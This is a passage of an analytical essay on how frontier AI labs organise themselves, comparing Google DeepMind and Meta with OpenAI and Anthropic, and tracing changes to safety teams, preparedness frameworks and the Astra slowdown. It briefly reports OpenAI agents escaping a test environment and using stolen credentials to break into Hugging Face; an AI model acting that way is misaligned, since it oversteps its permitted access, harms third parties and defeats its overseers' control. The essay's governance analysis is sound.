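Most of the detail comes from engineers and product staff. Yegge also spoke to some sales staff, but there is no well-known account of working in OpenAI's payroll department, where people are more likely to follow written procedures. Anthropic's accountants and lawyers had to produce a prospectus, which they could not have done by improvising.

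These accounts also go out of date quickly. French-Owen complained about uneven code in July 2025, but by that December, according to the company, Codex was reviewing every change OpenAI's engineers proposed. In a February 2026 interview, Every's *How OpenAI’s Codex Team Uses Their Coding Agent*, the host observed that within a month or two OpenAI had begun to promote Codex to a much wider audience than professional engineers, and the head of Codex agreed. Yegge wrote his essay before Anthropic listed on the stock market. Anthropic now has to report to its shareholders every quarter, which might push it to plan further ahead, or might just give its 90-day plans a fixed deadline.

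## The same technology inside Google and Meta

OpenAI and Anthropic are young companies with an unsettled product, so accounts of life inside them cannot show whether their 90-day plans and frequent reorganisations come from their youth or from the product. Google and Meta can help separate the two explanations because they are older companies whose AI units now compete directly with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google is 28 years old and Meta is 22, and both made fortunes from advertising long before they sold AI.

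If an unsettled product causes startup behaviour, as Burns and Stalker's theory suggests, the AI units inside Google and Meta should abandon plans and reorganise about as often as the independent labs do. If a company's youth causes it, these units should behave like the rest of Google and Meta, which have had decades to settle who does what.

| | Settled product | Unsettled product |
|---|---|---|
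| **Young company** | A new barbershop | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| **Old company** | Google's advertising business | Google DeepMind, Meta's AI groups |

On the product explanation, both entries in the right-hand column should behave like startups. On the youth explanation, both entries in the top row should. The two disagree about AI units in old companies, so those are the most useful cases. (They also disagree about the barbershop, but a barbershop is a poor guide to a company with thousands of engineers.)

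Google's advertising business is a useful comparison for Google DeepMind because both answer to the same chief executive and board. Advertisers bid to appear beside the results for certain searches and pay when somebody clicks, and Google has sold advertising this way for more than twenty years. If Google DeepMind is much more erratic than the advertising business, Google's general habits can't fully explain the difference.

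In *The AI opportunity* (Pichai, 2024), a memo to staff, Google's chief executive reorganized a group that contained both settled and unsettled products, and moved only the unsettled ones. The team behind the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, went to Google DeepMind, and the teams that worked on voice assistants for devices and homes went to the hardware division. Search, advertising, maps and shopping stayed together under a new head who had been a leader in advertising. This is only one memo, though, and AI is changing Google's advertisements too.

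### Google DeepMind

DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. For the next nine years Google ran it alongside its own research team, Google Brain. It merged the two on 20 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT launched. *Announcing Google DeepMind* (Hassabis, 2023) told staff that they needed to work faster and "simplify the way we make decisions". *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to keep from falling behind.

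Google has since drawn the lab closer to the rest of the company. In October 2024 it moved the Gemini app into DeepMind to get new models to users quickly. In June 2025 it gave Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, the additional job of Google's chief AI architect, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, stopped running the lab and became its chair. 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu took over the Gemini models, the app and the developer teams. The app has therefore had three senior executives above it in two years.

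Most of DeepMind's staff learned of the August changes as they became public (Cai, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, 2026). The next day, managers told them that several nontechnical teams would move from the lab into corporate Google. Google disputes that the lab is losing its independence. A spokesperson told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026). Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left on the day of the reshuffle to start a company, but Google said his departure was unrelated (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

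These four changes took place over about 40 months. OpenAI reportedly went through five or six reorganisations in the first seven and a half months of 2026. Google has probably made smaller changes that nobody reported, but its structure still looks much steadier than OpenAI's.

Google changes its AI models quickly. It released at least 13 general-purpose Gemini models between 18 November 2025 and 18 November 2026, according to the release notes in Google (2026) and later ones copied in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Frequent new versions are weak evidence of uncertainty, but some of these models lasted a surprisingly short time. Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August with an introductory price that was supposed to last until the end of the year, then replaced the model on 8 October. Five days later it launched Gemini 4 Argon as its most capable model for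 complex work. It plans to retire Argon on 15 December, nine weeks after the launch.

Google also announced a flagship model that it may never have released. In May 2026 it promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for "next month", and according to Nolan, it had missed three deadlines by August. Google's developer release notes up to 13 October, the day Argon came out, have no entry for the model.

Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delay on how Google had set its priorities. One told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 Google was focused on protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat, while its rivals worked on coding and agents. A year later, coding tools had become the basis for products for people who don't program, such as Claude Cowork. Google had failed to predict that demand a year ahead, though it knows more than almost any other company about what people look for online.

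DeepMind also resembles a startup in its dependence on a founder. Sergey Brin, who co-founded Google in 1998, no longer has an executive title, but Cai reports that he has been influencing how Google trains its models and pushing resources towards AI that can improve itself, a goal much like Anthropic's plan to "close the loop". An engineer who told Nolan that Brin was "incredibly hands-on" also described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Google's advertising business presumably has busy weeks too, but it can run without a founder's close involvement.

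### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta has reorganised its AI work much more often than Google. After Meta's Llama 4 model disappointed in the spring of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg put the company's AI projects into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, on 30 June. He hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data-labelling startup Scale AI, to run it as Meta's first chief AI officer (Fortune, 2025).

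In August Wang divided the group into four teams. According to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*, he led one, TBD Lab, while the others handled long-term research, products and infrastructure. He also dissolved a short-lived team called AGI Foundations, but nobody lost a job in this reorganization.

BTW Media counted Meta's split of its superintelligence labs into four units as the fourth major change to the company's AI structure in six months. That is about one every six weeks, the same rate as OpenAI's in 2026, though the people counting may define a reorganisation differently. *Meta splits its superintelligence labs into four units amid a strategy reboot* (Ali, 2025) reports that Meta's leaders called the split the last big structural change for now. Two months later, Meta cut about 600 jobs in the labs but spared TBD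 Lab.

The management structure was unusually flat. An organisation chart in *Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Mann and Huang, 2026) listed more than 60 leaders and researchers, nearly 30 of whom reported directly to Wang. Meeting each of them for half an hour a week would take him about 15 hours.

Meta then seems to have decided that it had too few managers. *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) reports that, after about a year of telling managers to write code, the company asked some engineers in an important AI division to lead teams again. *Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization* (dpa-AFX, 2026) identifies the division as Applied AI, which had just gone through another reorganisation. Lee's advice that young companies plan for managers early seems to apply to some older companies too.

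Meta also turned away from open models and then returned to them, at least in part, in about five months. For years it had been the best-known American company to publish its models for anyone to download. On 8 April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the new group's first model, but kept it closed, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a pivot from its earlier strategy. By 9 September it had launched a new family of open models and an AI assistant called Muse, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026).

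Muse is an agent that competes with OpenAI's Dots, released the same month. Tulloch, a leading researcher, had put off leaving Meta until after the launch.

The job changes in the rest of the company were larger than anything an independent lab could attempt. *Meta Reassigns 7,000 To AI Teams* (2026), from the small news site Guardian Liberty Voice, reports that Meta laid off 8,000 employees and moved 7,000 others to new AI work. Anthropic had fewer than 7,000 employees in total. Meta had reportedly also planned a restructuring around AI that would have eliminated thousands of jobs, but dropped it because the AI was not good enough, according to Shanklin's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (2026).

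The changes continued in November, when Meta bought Conductor, a startup whose app runs several coding agents at once, for its superintelligence group (Dina, 2026, *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*). Five days later Meta's head of infrastructure, Santosh Janardhan, who had joined in 2009, announced that he would leave in early 2027, according to 财经网's *Meta基础设施主管与工程联席主管将离职* (2026). At Google, the August reshuffle still appeared to be the most recent major one in early December. According to 凤凰网科技's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026), DeepMind was by then a product factory that had released everything from coding models to a generator of virtual worlds within a few weeks.

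### What the parent companies supply

Lundy's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of nearly $120 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That is more than four times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in the following quarter. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* points out that Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their existing businesses, while OpenAI may need to borrow. Micah Hill-Smith, whose firm compares AI models, told Nolan that having the best model is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, but that Google could do very well without it.

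This money may have made Google's AI unit calmer, since the company could miss three deadlines for a flagship model without running out of cash. But money also lets a company make sudden changes. Meta plans to spend over $600 billion in the United States in three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026), and it could afford to rebuild its AI group as soon as Zuckerberg lost patience with the old one.

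The parent companies also supply customers. *Gemini 3 and Antigravity, explained* (Smith, 2025) reports that Google put Gemini 3 into its search engine on the day it launched the model. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) say Meta's investors mostly want AI that keeps people on its apps and so sells more advertisements. An AI unit inside such a company knows much better than a young lab who its customers are and how the product will reach them, even if it doesn't know what the product will be.

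Google's cloud division needs the same scarce AI chips as DeepMind, and Cai reports that its leaders hoped Kavukcuoglu's promotion would ease the tension. According to 9to5Google (2026), Pichai told investors that Google's first priority was to supply the chips needed for frontier development. An independent lab also has to divide its chips between research and customers, as OpenAI did when it closed Sora, but it doesn't have to share them with an older business.

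Google and Meta both had legal and privacy departments long before they had chatbots, partly because regulators insisted. Google settled a case with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2011 by agreeing to run a privacy programme with independent audits for 20 years. Meta's 2019 settlement with the same agency cost it $5 billion and requires it to review privacy risks before launching any new or modified product, which should include Muse.

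These inherited reviews cover the harms that got the parent company into trouble. A privacy lawyer can ask what Muse does with a user's messages, but has no particular reason to ask whether the model behind it could help someone make a weapon. DeepMind can hold back a model after internal tests, but the delay Cai reports was for commercial reasons. Google postponed its flagship model by two months because tests showed it trailing rivals in areas such as coding.

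Google has also written down some of its rules for withdrawing products. In January 2026 it began to state a lifecycle stage and retirement timeline for some models. It gave developers more than three months' notice before shutting down Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 11 days' notice for the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro.

Google has reported to public shareholders since 2004 and Meta since 2012, so their directors are used to explaining results every quarter. Google still announced a date it couldn't meet, and Meta's directors can't easily restrain Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes. But public investors react quickly. Alphabet's shares fell 4% on the day of the DeepMind reshuffle, and Meta's rose 6% when it released Muse Spark.

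The clearest difference from a startup is that staff have little power over their leaders' decisions. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter against the deal, but Google kept the contract. DeepMind staff in London then tried to form a union, which Google declined to recognise voluntarily, though it offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. A staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023 brought back the chief executive in four days. Google employees who threaten to leave have much less leverage, because the company's advertising business would continue without them.

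### How much the comparison can prove

Two old companies and two young ones are a very small sample. Zuckerberg's impatience could account for most of what happened at Meta, and he might well have reorganised a settled business as often if it had been losing. An engineer told Nolan that when something at Google isn't working, the company's usual answer is "a huge reorg". Google and Meta both made their biggest changes after falling behind, so failure may explain those changes at least as well as uncertainty does. But Google fell behind partly because it guessed wrongly about what AI customers would want, and a company with a settled product rarely has to make such guesses.

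The four companies also copy one another. Google declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared, and three years later OpenAI declared one after Gemini 3. If Google hurries because OpenAI does, its speed is not independent evidence that an unsettled product makes companies hurry.

People carry habits between the companies too. In one week in June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) describes a researcher who left the startup Thinking Machines for OpenAI, where he had worked before, and joined Meta later the same year. Meta also chose a startup founder to run its AI group, so some of its startup behaviour may have come with him.

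Press coverage probably also exaggerates the contrast with advertising, because reporters write about nearly every departure from an AI lab but would rarely cover a reshuffle in a regional search advertising sales team.

A more serious difficulty is that an old company can contain a young unit. Meta Superintelligence Labs is only 17 months old, younger than Claude Code, and many of its people were new to one another. DeepMind is older than OpenAI, so it is a better test of whether an unsettled product is enough to make a lab behave like a startup. DeepMind does behave like one with its products, since it promised a flagship it may never have released and replaced other models within weeks. Its structure is only partly like a startup's, because it has reorganised far less often than Meta or OpenAI. Youth therefore seems to matter for structure, but this may depend on the age of the unit rather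 than the age of the company that owns it.

The comparison fairly strongly supports the view that the product, not the company's age, makes it hard to plan a year ahead in AI. It moderately supports the same explanation for loose and changing structures, since Meta fits it well and Google less so. It provides little evidence about safety controls, because the privacy reviews at Google and Meta came from old disputes with regulators. A better test will be possible if AI products ever stabilise. If Meta then stops reorganising while Zuckerberg is still in charge, the product explanation will have much stronger support.

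## How safety teams and safety rules have changed

OpenAI's frequent reorganisations have included its safety teams. It closed two in 2024 and had spread the work of a third across several groups by April 2025. In July 2026 it put its safety teams under an executive who is also responsible for research. OpenAI and Anthropic have also rewritten the rules meant to stop them from building or releasing a dangerous model.

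### Superalignment and AGI Readiness

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's share of the total would therefore shrink as the company bought more chips, falling to 4% if capacity grew fivefold.

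Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Salib, 2024, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*). OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members across its research groups, and Altman publicly agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

Salib, a law professor, concluded that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. He rejected the more innocent explanation, that the team's work had become unnecessary, because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to equally prestigious work on making models more capable instead of leaving. His argument is a good reason to think the two men were sincerely worried, but it is weaker evidence about OpenAI's motives, because Sutskever had voted to remove Altman six months earlier and might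 have found it hard to stay anyway.

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were prepared for AGI, resigned after more than six years, and other departments absorbed his team. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree. He left partly because of limits on what he could publish. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry.

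OpenAI disbanded the teams led by Leike and Brundage after they left, although Brundage's departure was much friendlier. This is typical of a startup, where a function often depends on a particular person. When a bank's head of internal audit leaves, by contrast, the bank appoints a replacement because the job exists whoever holds it.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in late 2023 to test whether new models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's first head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. The next head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role in spring 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI because he wanted to write code again. The newsletter Obsolete reported both changes and said OpenAI had announced neither.

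An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had spread preparedness work across several teams and put a committee of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, in charge of all decisions about it. The group's leaders would serve one-year terms, to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. A former employee said of the earlier arrangements, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

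OpenAI reorganised again when Johannes Heidecke left. He had run safety systems, including tests for dangerous abilities, since 2024. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in July 2026 that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who took the new role of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

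OpenAI was already under scrutiny that month because of an accident. A group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to find information they needed for a task. On 17 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the break-in, and had given responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams.

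An OpenAI spokesperson replied the next day, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," in a statement published in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

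The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. Both describe specialists leading separate areas, and nobody seems to have lost a job. They differ mostly on whether those specialists still make up a team. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that several teams shared the work.

It is better to judge the change by who now does the old team's work. The first version of OpenAI's framework required the team to do research and testing, keep the framework up to date, and send the Safety Advisory Group regular reports combining the evidence. OpenAI's statement names areas in which experts do the testing but leaves unclear who combines their results, although Jain is the obvious candidate. Constantin objects that no single team now has a complete view. If OpenAI is right about who reports to whom, one person may have that view, but she also runs a large department.

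### Three dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI gave few details but said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

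The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, the outside organisation it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. He had been working with other companies to preserve people's ability to monitor AI. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

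Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee whose job is to help an outside investigator may still break a rule about what to show the investigator, especially if the rule is vague. Outsiders cannot judge the accounts without seeing the messages. The letter also complained that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to disagree, which could be true whoever was right. A safety researcher who saw three colleagues dismissed over sensitive information might well hesitate to tell an outsider about a problem.

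The researchers had also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a trial that the company began in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The trial is evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI wanted to shut METR out, though it doesn't explain the dismissals.

### Separate safety teams or safety staff everywhere

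Most of OpenAI's reorganisations have moved safety staff closer to the people who build its models. There is a reasonable case for this, which Simo summarised by claiming that safety at OpenAI is "everyone's job".

A safety specialist who works beside the engineers can object to a bad design before anyone builds it, and also learns sooner how the product fails. If it takes six months to learn enough to write a good test, a specialist who joins four months before launch will have the test ready two months after launch, instead of the six months it would take if they joined at launch.

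Safety teams may also have more influence when they are close to research. Superalignment was a separate team with famous leaders and a public pledge, but Leike still could not get enough computing power. An executive who runs both research and safety can move computing power between them without persuading another department.

But she can also move them the other way. If a safety lead asks Glaese to hold back a model her researchers have spent months on, she has to disappoint half her organisation. A separate safety chief would not have that conflict, though the chief executive still might.

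Splitting up the specialists creates another problem, because dangers can combine. Suppose one expert finds a model too weak at biology to help design a dangerous virus, and another finds it fairly good at breaking into computers, but not good enough to cause alarm. The model might still break into a laboratory's files and take the information it couldn't work out itself. Neither expert's tests would cover this unless it was someone's job to consider combinations.

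OpenAI's safety staff, including the head of safety, have no formal veto over a launch. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject the group's advice, with oversight from the board's safety committee.

Banks have long used a compromise in which risk managers often sit near the traders and know the trades well, but report to a chief risk officer who does not work for the head of trading. OpenAI's specialists similarly report to a head of safety, but its safety and research teams are both under Glaese, well below the level of the chief executive.

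### OpenAI's changing limits

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a substantially different version in April 2025.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Only if its risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | If it has High capability, only once safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Continuing to develop it | Only if its risk after safeguards is "high" or lower | If it has Critical capability, only with sufficient safeguards during development |
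| A rival releases a dangerous model | No exception | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |
| Persuasion and manipulation | One of the main risk categories | No longer a main category |

Fortune (2025) contrasted OpenAI's old promise not to release anything above "medium risk" with its new willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. The new limit looks much looser, but the old one applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so a dangerous model with excellent safeguards could have passed under either version.

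The exception for rivals is more important. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may use it only if overall risk does not rise. That condition is hard to apply. If another company's model already helps criminals attack hospital computers, OpenAI could argue that a second such model adds little harm, and a third company could then cite OpenAI's model to make the same argument.

The revision also tightened some rules, with OpenAI promising to publish reports on how well its safeguards work as well as on what its models can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on the forum LessWrong, called the new version clearer and welcomed its attention to models that misbehave inside the company before release. But the reviewer thought it wasn't "much of a commitment", because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked. Obsolete reports that Steven Adler, a former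 OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see an update but objected that OpenAI had quietly dropped its promise to test versions of its models with extra training in dangerous subjects. Those tests would show what a determined misuser could get out of the models.

The law now limits how freely OpenAI can change its safety rules. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit the law in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). California requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They may still weaken it, but if they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

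OpenAI announced another revision in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it explained that models had become dangerous enough to need more protection during training and internal testing, before release. OpenAI had learned this partly from its own accident, and the changes it described made its practices stricter.

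### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels that biology laboratories use for dangerous germs, and each higher level required stronger protections. Under the policy, if Anthropic's models became more capable than its protections could handle, Anthropic would pause training until the protections caught up.

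Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in October 2024 to make it more flexible. The new version tied each set of protections more closely to specific dangerous abilities and lengthened the interval between routine assessments from three months to six. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level of protection for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The policy placed a real burden on Anthropic in this case. But eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered some attacks by insiders. The timing suggests that Anthropic adjusted the requirement to what it could meet, although it may have discovered that the rule was impractical only as the launch approached.

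The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued in its new policy that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without strong protections, "that could result in a world that is less safe", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In the same update, Anthropic introduced regular public reports on the risks of its models.

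Anthropic makes a serious argument that if the most careful of four equally advanced labs stops for a year, the other three will probably reach the next dangerous ability anyway, and the careful lab will have less influence over how they handle it. But all four labs can reason this way. Each may sincerely prefer that everybody stop, yet carry on because it expects the others to. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development, which fits its argument because a pause by everybody would not put the careful lab at a disadvantage.

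Because of OpenAI's exception for rivals and Anthropic's withdrawal, part of each company's caution now depends on what its competitors do.

The timing of Anthropic's reversal also matters, because a promise to pause requires no sacrifice while models are too weak to trigger it. Anthropic withdrew the promise as its models were becoming much more powerful, four months before it released a safer version of Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities. Axios reports that Anthropic was "deliberately more conservative" with that release, so the company was still cautious, but it had withdrawn a promise that outsiders could have held it to.

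### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests before a launch from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI told Obsolete that its practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that descriptions of reduced testing were not very fair.

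A shorter schedule doesn't have to mean less testing, because a program can put ten thousand questions to a model overnight, while an expert might manage fifty a day. The 2025 framework therefore relies mainly on automated tests, supplemented by in-depth expert reviews. But automated tests check for failures that somebody has already thought of. An expert who spends two months with a model may find a kind of failure that nobody anticipated, and a shorter schedule is most likely to cut this work. Expert review matters more when the product has changed, because the old tests then cover less of what it can do.

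A lab can also save time by deciding that a model does not need a full safety report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025, saying the model was "not a frontier model". Earlier that year, OpenAI released Deep Research, a research tool, weeks before publishing a safety report that called the tool a frontier model.

### Two readings of the revisions

Holden Karnofsky argued in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that labs should publish rules for dangerous models early, even though the rules would be rough. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Under the commitments he proposed, if a model can, for example, guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company must delay it unless certain protections are in place. People who disagree about how soon such a model will exist can still agree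 on these rules.

Karnofsky expected labs to improve these commitments as they learned. Waiting for a mature science of AI testing could leave labs without rules when dangerous abilities arrive, whereas a published draft gives critics and governments something to work on. On this view, frequent revisions are a sign that the process is working.

This is close to Ries's advice that startups release an imperfect product and learn from the response. One weakness of applying it to safety rules is that people outside a lab cannot opt out of an unfinished rule the way customers can stop using an unfinished product they dislike.

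In *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, Raymond Arnold (2023) doubts the companies more than the rules. He points out that many plans for safe AI rely on the rarely stated assumption that a company will actually stop when its next model would be too dangerous. He gives several reasons why it may not, and they become stronger as a company grows.

Somebody has to recognize when it is time to pause work, which is hardest when a pause would wreck an important plan. Managers then have to find something for everyone to do. Idle staff who don't know the plan for the pause may worry about losing their jobs and press for work to resume, while staff with vague instructions may carry on improving the model. Researchers who think the pause is silly can join a competitor, and product teams that never accepted the idea of pausing may keep working anyway.

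Arnold therefore advises a small lab to stay small until it has a good safety culture and a plan for preserving it. OpenAI and Anthropic did the opposite, and most of OpenAI's employees joined after the company had written its first framework. He also thinks leaders should make the ability to stop one of their top three priorities, though he admits he can't argue persuasively for such a strong claim.

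Arnold's comparisons with other industries are suggestive but rest on little evidence. One hospital group in Iowa claimed a large fall in serious accidents after an eight-year campaign, twice as long as ChatGPT has existed, but he isn't sure he believes its figures. A former biology lab worker told him that staff there did the least safety work they could get away with, while managers tried to have their labs classified in the lowest category they could defend. OpenAI may have done the same when it decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, though that decision may simply have been correct.

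If Karnofsky is right, we should expect companies to revise their rules in response to new evidence, making them more exact and sometimes stricter. If Arnold is right, companies will tend to loosen a rule when it is about to require a sacrifice. OpenAI's August 2026 changes fit Karnofsky's account well, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise fits Arnold's. OpenAI's 2025 revision has elements of both, as does Anthropic's conduct before Claude Opus 4, when it narrowed a standard and then went to the expense of meeting the rest of it.

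The revisions alone can't show whether frontier labs still behave like startups, because a company may ignore a strict rule or act carefully after weakening one. A better test is how a lab acted when its own rule required it to slow down.

### When OpenAI slowed Astra

The clearest case so far began on 6 August 2026. After several days of tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had rated no earlier model above High.

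It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security standards, as its framework required for models at the Critical level. Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of what the model could do in cyberattacks.

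By 18 August OpenAI had gone further, pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of such training was still on hold while it looked for more evidence that the models would behave well, as was a significant share of its other work on Astra. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

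OpenAI's new monitoring system will be a continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches. Earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. If the new system raises the most serious kind of alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to halt the activity. This rule helps with one of Arnold's worries, because nobody has to persuade others to stop.

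On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level. It released the model two days later, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this would also prevent some legitimate work by companies and agencies looking for their own security weaknesses.

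The framework seems to have made a real difference. OpenAI had written down in advance what a Critical model would require, and it acted within a day of suspecting it had one. It could not have expected the delay to help it commercially, and Anthropic and Google were free to continue.

The rule was not the only influence on OpenAI, though. The Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, had already led the company to pause some work and had embarrassed it in public. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But a company that has just had an accident is much more willing to stop than one that has only read about the risk, so we can't tell whether the framework would have been enough without the break-in.

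The slowdown was also easier than the indefinite pause Arnold was writing about, in which nobody knows how to make the next model safe or how long it will take to find out. OpenAI's slowdown was partial, so most employees still had something to do, and the company restarted each project once it met the new requirements. The engineers largely knew what to build: stronger isolation, tighter network controls and better monitoring.

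Other delays are weaker evidence. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages over nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse, but it had no safety framework then. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model that anyone could download, saying that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests, and the company released it less than a month later. Before the release, OpenAI trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what someone could achieve by misusing it. Adler had criticised OpenAI for no longer promising tests much like this one.

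## Outside assessments of the labs' risk controls

OpenAI decided for itself when Astra had become too dangerous, how much to slow it down and when to release it. Outsiders know about this mostly from OpenAI's announcements. In older hazardous industries, people with no stake in the launch would normally check such decisions.

Suppose a chemical company needs to replace an old pressure valve, but the plant manager wants to wait because the work would stop production for a week. A risk officer, a senior executive who runs none of the plants, can object and take the decision to the board. The board's risk committee, a small group of directors, can order the manager to replace the valve. Internal auditors, who work for the company but report to the board, check whether staff inspect the valve as often as the rules require. External auditors make similar checks, but they work for another firm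 and their careers don't depend on the company.

A company needs more than one of these controls because each has a weakness. Directors meet only a few times a year and act on what others tell them. Internal auditors know the company well, but it pays their salaries. External auditors are more independent but may not know what to ask about.

### Scores for written rules

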